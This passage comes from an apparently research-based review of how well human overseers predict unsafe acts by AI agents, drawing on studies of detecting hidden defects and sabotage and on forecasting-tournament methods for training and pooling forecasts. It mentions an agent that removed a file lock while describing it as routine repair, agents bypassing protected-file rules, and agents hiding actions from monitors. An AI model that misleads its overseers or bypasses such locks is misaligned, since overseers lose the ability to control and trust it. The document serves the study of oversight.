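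This doesn't help if the overseer privately fears a miss much more than the charges reflect. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that no payment scheme can guarantee honesty from forecasters who have their own stake in the decision. The employer has to trade off its budget, each report's influence on the decision and the room for manipulation. The paper also shows that the Brier score minimizes worst-case manipulation, so it may be the better basis for pay even if the evaluator prefers the log score for analysis. A team can reduce each person's influence by averaging several overseers' forecasts before comparing them with the threshold, and by making someone else responsible for the decision to let a run continue.

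## How well people have predicted AI behaviour

Researchers have rarely asked people for the probability that an AI agent will do something unsafe and then checked the answers against what the agent did. More often they have asked people how suspicious an unfinished sequence of actions looks, how confident they are in an agent's finished work, or whether a chatbot will get a question right. People have done well on short, invented sequences and much worse on other tasks.

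### Seeing an unethical act coming

The best result for people comes from *PreAct-Bench*, which uses pairs of sequences of agent actions. An AI model wrote the sequences and gave one of each pair a hidden unethical aim. In one sequence, an agent working on university admissions publishes the selection criteria, changes the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses which applicants would suit which academics. Each step is defensible, but together they could be preparation for choosing favoured candidates in advance.

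The researchers sampled 40 of the 200 sequences in each of five domains and had at least two people rate each one from 0 to 5. All the raters had a degree, and those who read the cybersecurity and legal sequences had a background in the field. They saw one sequence at a time, because seeing a pair side by side would have revealed the answer. Their average F1 was 0.907, and their lowest was 0.865, on politics.

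F1 doesn't measure how sure the raters were, and it depends on the mix of cases. Half the benchmark's sequences are unethical, so someone who answered "unethical" every time without reading them would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. That gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667.

The researchers also dropped anyone whose own F1 was below 0.3. On a balanced set, this rule removes raters who flag too few prefixes but keeps those who flag too many. A rater who flagged one in six unethical prefixes and no ethical ones would have an F1 of 0.29 and be dropped, while one who flagged every prefix would stay. An employer scoring its overseers can't leave out the complacent ones after seeing how the runs ended.

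The raters agreed only moderately, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.46 and falling to 0.36 on cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.907. On a balanced set, two people with that score would each be wrong about 10% of the time and could disagree on at most about 20% of the prefixes, so alpha should be nearly 0.6 or higher. The agreement figure may include raters whom the researchers later dropped, or the F1 may come from combined ratings. People scored only 0.76 to 0.86 on the complete sequences, even though these include the unethical act, so those figures may use a different measure.

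The benchmark's base-rate calculation applies to people as well as software. People who flagged 90.7% of the unethical sequences and passed 90.7% of the ethical ones would have an F1 of 0.907 on a balanced set. But only 46% of their flags would be correct at the benchmark's 8% base rate, and 16% at Transluce's 1.9%.

The researchers did not test the ratings for calibration against outcomes. One AI model wrote all the sequences, and each has only five to ten steps, whereas an overseer may have to find the same warning signs among hundreds of routine tool calls.

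### Confidence in work that has a hidden fault

Programmers did far worse at noticing faults in a coding agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

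After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a defect (79%). In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was barely higher when they had caught the defect (4.30) than when they had missed it (4.12).

The researchers then showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but average confidence on these tasks barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no evidence of better calibration. The gap between confidence and success narrowed because people caught more defects. Everyone received the feedback, so practice alone may explain the improvement in detection.

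Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Participants rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points higher on average for the task in which they caught the defect. But they might have given the higher rating because they had found something. People also spent longer on the task when they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code.

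People with more programming skill caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents for multi-step work made no detectable difference.

An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. This suggests that inserting a test transcript into an overseer's work could sharpen attention for a very short time.

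All of this concerns detection, and a score of 4 out of 5 is not a probability. Detection still matters for forecasting, because an overseer who has missed a fault in the prefix will start with a mistaken view of the agent.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read an AI model's answer to a question, together with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date, but the study measured both the calibration and the discrimination of participants' probabilities.

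People were poor at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, where 0.50 is chance. The models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigned to its answer, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants couldn't see this number, so much of the information in the models' calculations didn't reach them through the explanations.

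People's calibration error, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, it came mostly from overconfidence. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly across levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only 55% and 50% right. Anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. Similarly, an overseer would seem to underestimate the risk in a test enriched with unsafe runs if nobody disclosed the share of those runs.

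Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In a further experiment, participants' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Most participants couldn't check the content. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time and scored about as well as it did.

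People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This depends on the model giving an honest signal of its confidence. Terra's commentary in the locked-file run gave no such signal, so an overseer who relied on its tone would have had no warning.

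### Generalising from what a model has done

Overseers often have to predict a model's behaviour in one situation from what they have seen in another. Watching a model for longer did not help people predict its behaviour in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, May 2026). In the study, 246 people read a chatbot's standing instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the same traits again.

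The researchers compared these ratings with scores taken from the model's internal activity. To get a score for empathy, they averaged the activity behind empathetic replies and the activity behind unempathetic ones, and took the difference as a direction. The score is how far the model's current activity lies along that direction. With ratings and scores both scaled to run from −1 to 1, a person's error is

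√(⅙ × Σ (rating − score)²),

summed over the six traits.

People's error rose after they chatted without seeing the scores, from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character. The researchers then showed some participants a chart of the scores during a second conversation. These participants' later ratings were about a third of a standard deviation closer to the model's average scores than the ratings of people without a chart (d = −0.36). A chart that updated after every message worked better than a fixed one. People who never saw a chart became more confident during the study in their ability to predict the chatbot, but did not get better at it.

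The chart displayed the same scores that counted as the truth, which weakens this result. Karny and colleagues argue that people couldn't simply copy the answer, since they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single turn. But someone who trusted the chart would still move their ratings towards the scores, whether or not the scores matched the chatbot's behaviour. One participant ignored the chart, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score was negative on every turn, so the rating counted as a large error, though someone reading the replies might agree with the participant. The scores did closely track the trait levels that the researchers had asked for in test instructions, but only in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment shows that people can learn to read a display of internal activity.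 Testing whether that helps them predict an unsafe act would require outcomes defined by what the model did.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from a single AI answer. They asked people how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on the data to predict when people would, and its predictions suggest that people change their estimate more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than a right one (32%).

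They called this pattern of revision the human generalization function and used it to compare eight AI models. If b is a person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if not, the belief scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

and higher is better. The weight α reflects the cost of a wrong answer, and suits someone who would use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With a threshold of 50%, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best. With a threshold of 99%, they fitted GPT-4 worst, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that people become overconfident about more capable models.

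That conclusion rests on small differences. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. Nearly all of the score's weight at that threshold is on questions the model got wrong, so these scores imply that people thought a wrong answer had about a 61% to 63% chance of being right, whichever model produced it. The beliefs were also estimates from the fitted language model, not reports from people who had used GPT-4. The score is improper in the same way as absolute error, so it can't show whether beliefs were calibrated.

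*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players see a question and enter a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. They do this before seeing the outcome, as overseers should when they are tested. Carlini's impression was that most people who speak confidently about what language models can never do don't know what current ones can do. The questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini expected later models to behave very differently. An overseer's record with one version of an agent may likewise be weak evidence of their skill with the next.

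Experts have had trouble predicting how training changes a model. In early 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user also made it give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, one of the team, as saying that respondents found the real results highly surprising. It also says that some people claimed after publication to have expected the results all along, so the survey had to be done beforehand to avoid this hindsight bias.

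However, the survey is weak evidence about forecasting skill. Evans called it "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A rating of surprise can't be scored like a probability. Researchers are also most likely to run such a survey when their results have already surprised them, so these surveys will tend to make experts look bad. The finding itself held up when Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in models from three families by training them on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. One commenter objected that bad medical advice is much closer to other bad advice than insecure code is, so how far the effect spreads is still in dispute.

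### Limits on predicting an agent from its behaviour

Some of these failures may not be the forecaster's fault. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that watching an agent in one setting, no matter how long, can leave its choices in another undetermined. They assume an agent that is easier to predict than most, because it has a model of what causes what, knows the true effects of its actions in the observed setting, and always takes the action it expects to work best.

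Their example is a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the patients observed so far, 40% have healthy blood pressure. A works for all of these and B for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for one patient in three. Now the agent has to treat people who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

An observer can't tell which treatment the agent will choose, although A is the obvious forecast. Patients whose blood pressure was healthy without the drug may differ from the remaining 60% in other ways, such as fitness, and nobody has seen how either treatment works in that 60% once the drug has corrected their blood pressure. A might fail in all of them or succeed in all of them, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal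 models that fit every observation equally well. In one, A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The agent's choice depends on which model it has learned, and an observer can't tell which one that is.

In a simple case like this one, the general rule is short. For each action a, let h<sub>a</sub> be the share of observed cases in which the new condition already held, and g<sub>a</sub> the share in which it held and the action also succeeded. The success rate under the new condition must lie between g<sub>a</sub> and g<sub>a</sub> + 1 − h<sub>a</sub>. An observer can rule out action b only if some other action a satisfies

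g<sub>a</sub> > g<sub>b</sub> + 1 − h<sub>b</sub>,

so that the worst case for a is better than the best case for b. For the treatments, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so the observer can't rule out B. If 95% of the observed patients had already had healthy blood pressure, each range would be only five percentage points wide, and the forecast would usually be easy.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if only one action remains. Weak predictability may be enough for safety when the excluded action is the dangerous one.

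An overseer's experience with an agent helps most when the new run resembles earlier ones, and much less after someone changes the agent's permissions or gives it a new tool. This limit may be weaker for an overseer who can read the agent's reasoning as well as observe its behaviour. It also affects discrimination more than calibration, because someone who can't tell which of two actions the agent prefers can still say 50%, and be right about half the time over many such cases.

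### What researchers have measured

| Study | What people judged | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PreAct-Bench* | Whether a sequence was heading for an unethical act | Not measured | F1 only |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Whether finished code met the requirements | Confidence from 1 to 5, not probabilities | Confidence nearly the same for caught and missed defects |
| Karny and colleagues | How strongly a chatbot showed six traits | Distance from internal scores, not probabilities | Not measured |
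| Steyvers and colleagues | Whether an answer was right | Measured; overconfident on multiple-choice questions | AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 |
| Vafa and colleagues | Whether a model would answer another question correctly | Improper score on estimated beliefs | Not measured |

Researchers have measured calibration in the strict sense only for predictions of AI answers to exam and trivia questions. They have measured discrimination in one other setting, which is closer to an overseer's work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people read research transcripts and gave probabilities that the work had been sabotaged. They told sabotaged work from honest work with an AUC of 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

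None of these studies reports resolution, but an AUC gives a rough idea of it. The estimates here assume that half the answers are right, and that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. With people's AUC of 0.59, even perfectly recalibrated forecasts would improve on the Brier score of a constant 50% forecast by only about 2.5%. With the AUC of 0.75 that the models' internal confidence achieved, the improvement would be nearly 20%. Correcting people's overconfidence would therefore have made their forecasts better calibrated but not much more useful.

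No study in the table asked people for the probability that an agent would commit a defined unsafe act later in its run, then scored their forecasts against what the agent did. An evaluator could make a first attempt with Lim and Neo's locked-file sessions, which have known bypass rates. The evaluator could show overseers the session prefixes with and without the rule against editing protected files, and compare their forecasts with those rates.

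## Selecting, training and combining overseers: evidence from forecasting tournaments

An organisation that wants good forecasts from its overseers has to choose people, train them and combine their estimates. Hardly anyone has studied these steps for forecasts of what AI agents will do, so the best evidence comes from forecasts of world politics. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of hundreds of political and economic events.

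### The Good Judgment Project

Five university research groups entered the tournament, each with its own volunteers. One, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the rest that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for more than three months on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time. The project averaged their Brier scores over the days a question was open.

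*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the project ran inside the tournament. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course and others to none, and had some work alone and others in online teams. The course took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, about 2% of the total, into five separate teams and called them superforecasters.

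The table gives average Brier scores from the second year. The project used Brier's original scale, so these figures are half the published ones.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

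In the middle weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. Superforecasters scored 51% lower than untrained people working alone. Their forecasts in a question's first week were slightly better than those of untrained people working alone in its last week.

Random assignment makes the results for training and teamwork fairly trustworthy. The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because the project chose them for their past accuracy. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams and 1.4 among people working alone. Their advantage therefore combines talent, strong teammates and more effort. An employer that promotes its best overseers without giving them more time for each run may see a much smaller advantage.

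Better forecasters can still do worse on a particular event. In one tournament question, forecasters estimated the probability that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate, and lowered their estimates as months passed without a fatal confrontation. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question and untrained individuals 0.66, where lower is better, so a manager who reviewed only that incident would have preferred the weaker group.

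### Choosing people by their record

Differences in forecasting skill lasted. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years of the tournament. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered about 15 questions each. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy.

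*Book Review* (2016), an essay on Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next as 0.65. With that correlation, someone who is two standard deviations better than average one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next, because part of the first result was luck. Yet *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group did not fall back towards the average in either of two years, perhaps because working in new teams improved their accuracy enough to offset the loss of luck. Some individuals did fall back, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

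Aptitude tests predicted accuracy much less well. Combined scores for intelligence and for political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, and a test of open-minded thinking had a correlation of 0.10. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences in accuracy between people, while 0.65 accounts for 42%. The tests might predict accuracy better in a more ordinary group, since these volunteers scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a test of reflective thinking. One intelligence test's correlation with accuracy also fell over time, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

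An employer should therefore choose overseers mainly by how well they have forecast. But 15 questions were enough in the tournament only because its events were far from rare. Fifteen ordinary runs would probably include no unsafe act, so selecting overseers requires a test set enriched with unsafe acts. The evaluator should then check the chosen overseers on new runs, where some of their apparent advantage will disappear.

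### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can improve by correcting a consistent bias, by learning more about the event, or by becoming less erratic. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for separating these three sources of improvement.

They explain information, bias and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should always say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These forecasts vary with the outcome, and that variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% without seeing a toss, and that error is bias. A third forecaster mistakes the toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss, and says 50% after a head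 and 0% after a tail. These forecasts are right on average, but their variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is noise.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity Z that adds up everything relevant, and the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster perceives a distorted version of it, F. Both follow bell curves, and Z has a variance of 1. Then

- bias = mean of F − mean of Z
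- information = covariance of F and Z
- noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z.

Forecasters who don't know about their own bias and noise report Φ(F/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. Training lowered individuals' noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left their bias and information almost unchanged, even though the course had warned them about common biases. Lower noise accounted for nearly 90% of the improvement in accuracy. Superforecasters had less noise, less bias and more information than untrained individuals, and noise accounted for about half of the difference in accuracy. The researchers estimate that removing all noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about 50%, and that removing bias and supplying perfect information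 would each cut it by about 25%.

Noise may matter in a different way when events are rare. In this model, the average forecast is

Φ((m + bias) / √(1 + noise)),

where m is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to the base rate. For a base rate of 2%, m is −2.05. An unbiased overseer with a noise level of 0.91 would give an average forecast of 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. At the trained forecasters' level of 0.70, the average would be 5.8%, and at the superforecasters' 0.28 it would be 3.5%. An erratic overseer can therefore look like an alarmist, because a forecast near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. Nobody has measured overseers' noise, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

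An evaluator can detect some noise by giving an overseer the same prefix twice, a few weeks apart, without mentioning the repeat. If the forecasts are 3% and 15%, at least one is off by 6 percentage points or more. Noise in the model also includes consistent reactions to irrelevant cues, which this check misses. For example, an overseer who raises the forecast whenever an agent uses the word "override" will do so both times.

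### Calibration and feedback

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined nearly 500,000 of the project's forecasts. They compared the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. On average, forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. Training reduced this to 2.0, teamwork to 2.8, and both together to 0.7.

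The forecasters were worst calibrated at the extreme, where overseers of rare acts make most of their forecasts. They were right only 84% of the time when they were completely certain, and 90% of the time when they were 95% confident. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues trace much of this to a failure to update, since forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open came true only about 70% of the time. IARPA also tried to avoid questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. So an employer can't judge from the tournament's excellent average calibration whether its overseers can distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

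The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored did well too, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. But Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that it might not be fair to compare them with the experts in earlier studies, who did worse. The scored forecasts came from the analysts' everyday reports, while IARPA deliberately picked hard questions. The analysts' scale was also coarse for rare events. In an example from Policy Options, "very unlikely" stood for one in ten, three times the action threshold of one in thirty used in earlier examples. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are.

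Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, and many researchers attribute this to the feedback they get. They learn within a day whether it rained, and the answer is rarely in dispute. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback also helped the volunteers in their tournament. But the volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, so the tournament doesn't show that feedback caused their good calibration.

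Overseers can get feedback as quickly as weather forecasters do, but most of it will come from runs with no unsafe act. An overseer who forecasts 100 runs a week at a 2% base rate will see about two unsafe acts a week. Seeing 100 would take about 50 weeks, and the agent may have changed by then.

#### Learning from an AI's probabilities

Simply telling people whether they were right doesn't seem to improve their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier studies that support this, including one from 2025. The training programmes that have worked, including some from 2023 and 2024, mostly combine expert teaching with personal feedback. They are expensive, and measuring one person's calibration well enough to give that feedback often takes 100 or more judgments.

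The paper, published in November 2026, tests a method that requires fewer resources. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that each image of white blood cells showed cancer. Half of the images did. The novices practised on 100 images with the correct answers and on 100 more with the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without help. During the practice with AI predictions, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers.

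Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. That group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' hardly changed. Its calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, still far from the ideal of 1. The novices had been right about 70% of the time, but nearly half of their answers had been 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The cautious-probability group discriminated no better than the others, so its members had learned to be less certain in general without learning which cells were difficult.

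The same display could worsen forecasts of rare acts. In the experiment, half the cells were cancerous, so moving forecasts towards 50% also moved them towards the base rate. If the base rate is 2%, an overseer who learns from a cautious AI to say 10% instead of 2% becomes worse calibrated. An employer that tries this should choose probabilities that err towards the base rate. Participants were also tested in the same session as they practised, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

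### Combining forecasts

Teams in the tournament beat people who worked alone. In one first-year condition, people worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts. They did better than people who worked alone without seeing it but worse than the teams, which suggests that hearing other people's reasons helps more than seeing their forecasts.

Discussion also has risks, because the most confident person may sway the others and people may hold back doubts to keep the peace. Moore and colleagues suspect that their teams avoided these problems because the members were strangers who never met face to face and had no goal except accuracy. Overseers are colleagues, and one may be another's manager. They should therefore record a private forecast, discuss their reasons, and then record a second private forecast. The project didn't test this sequence, but the first forecasts would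 let an evaluator measure each person's skill and see whether the discussion helped.

#### Averaging

Suppose each overseer's forecast contains a random error with variance v, unrelated to the outcome or to the others' errors. That error adds v to one overseer's expected Brier score but only v/n to the score of an average of n overseers. Averaging four forecasts therefore removes three quarters of the added score, but it can't remove an error that all the overseers share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues confirm in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

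Combining forecasts can make them much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate technology and other fields. On the 38 questions settled so far, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

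The choice of average matters for rare acts. If three overseers forecast 2%, 5% and 30%, the ordinary average is 12.3% and the median is 5%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 7.2%. Averaging log-odds is a sensible default when the disagreement is mostly noise, because an ordinary average of noisy forecasts will be too high when the event is rare. But the overseer who said 30% may have noticed something the others missed, and all three methods would hide it. The team should find out why that person is worried before averaging the forecasts.

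#### Pushing the average outward

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose the base rate of unsafe acts is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Three overseers read different parts of a long transcript, and each finds one clue that multiplies the odds by five. Each reports odds of 5 to 49, or 9.3%, so their average is also 9.3%. If the clues are independent, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds by 125 to get 72%.

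The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm corrected for this by moving the average towards the extremes, which forecasters call extremizing. It also gave more weight to some forecasters than to others and discounted old forecasts. For overseers, a suitable formula is

pooled log-odds = B + a(M − B),

where B is the log-odds of the base rate, M is the average of the overseers' log-odds, and a sets the size of the push. In the example, a = 1 leaves the forecast at 9.3%, a = 1.5 raises it to 19%, and a = 3 gives the correct 72%.

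Pushing the pooled forecast away from the base rate makes it less accurate when the overseers all know the same things. If all three had found the same clue, 9.3% would already be the right forecast, and setting a to 3 would raise it to 72%. Moore and colleagues mention a method that sets the size of the push by how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Overseers who have read the same prefix share nearly all their evidence, so a team should start with a = 1 and increase it only if past runs with known outcomes show that the pooled forecasts were too close to the base rate.

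The direction of the adjustment matters too. Moving every forecast towards the nearer of 0% and 100% works tolerably for elections, but here it would lower the 9.3% forecast even though all three overseers had found a reason to worry. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, without reference to the base rate, turns 9.3% into 3.2%. That is just below the action threshold of one in thirty, so the team would let the run continue.

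### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have made large errors about AI, in both directions. AI systems improved faster than participants in the 2022 tournament expected. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four measures of progress, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. For gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Across all settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that continued existing trends.

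A later survey asked 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, to predict the state of the field at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts of test scores were mostly close. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They did much worse on revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to make $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

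Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Three related decisions by one company are very little evidence, however.

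Forecasters erred in the opposite direction about a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete biology tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

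| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to only about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the true success rate with AI could be from 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 16% is slightly above that range, and the virologists' 40% is far above it. With only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, the difference between them could be due to chance.

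Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both cases. This made their forecasts less accurate when AI was improving quickly on tests and more accurate when its practical effect turned out to be small. A good general forecaster may therefore start from a sensible base rate and still be slow to notice that a new agent behaves differently from the last one. Subject knowledge won't necessarily fix this, since the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions.

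### From world politics to agents

Overseers can build a track record faster than tournament forecasters. Participants in the Good Judgment Project answered about 121 questions each in two years, while an overseer might forecast that many runs in a week or two. The employer can also rerun the agent from the same prefix, so it could measure overseers' noise and calibration within months, even with few unsafe acts.

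Forecasting tournaments covered varied topics, so mistakes about Greek debt had little to do with mistakes about North Korea. For a typical pair of questions, the correlation between people's forecasts was only about 0.12. Runs of the same agent can share a hidden fault, and an overseer who misunderstands that fault will be wrong about all of those runs. A high score on 1,000 runs of one agent may therefore be weaker evidence of lasting skill than a high score on 100 unrelated questions.

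The tournament also rewarded research. Volunteers had months to read the news and revise their forecasts, and the best of them did so repeatedly. An overseer may have ten minutes with a transcript and no other source. Technical skill probably matters more in that situation, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where more skilled programmers caught more hidden defects. Employers should test for it separately, because the tournament's general knowledge tests are no substitute.

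The biggest difference from forecasting tournaments is that an agent may try to look harmless. Some tournament questions were about secretive governments, but forecasters could compare many independent reports. An agent writes much of the transcript that its overseers read. If it describes removing a lock as routine repair, as GPT-5.6 Terra did, every overseer reads the same misleading account. Suppose ten overseers each forecast 1% for a run whose true risk is 50%. Averaging their forecasts still gives 1%, and pushing that average away from a 2% base rate would lower it further. Team discussion could help if one member checks the tool calls and persuades the others, but it could also spread the agent's explanation.

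An employer can test whether training and averaging still help when an agent hides its actions. It could randomly assign overseers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams, as the Good Judgment Project did. Half of the unsafe runs would come from agents instructed to conceal what they were doing, and half from agents that did not try to conceal it. If training and averaging improve scores only on the runs without concealment, the employer will know not to rely on them against agents that hide their actions.

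## Evidence from clinical prediction

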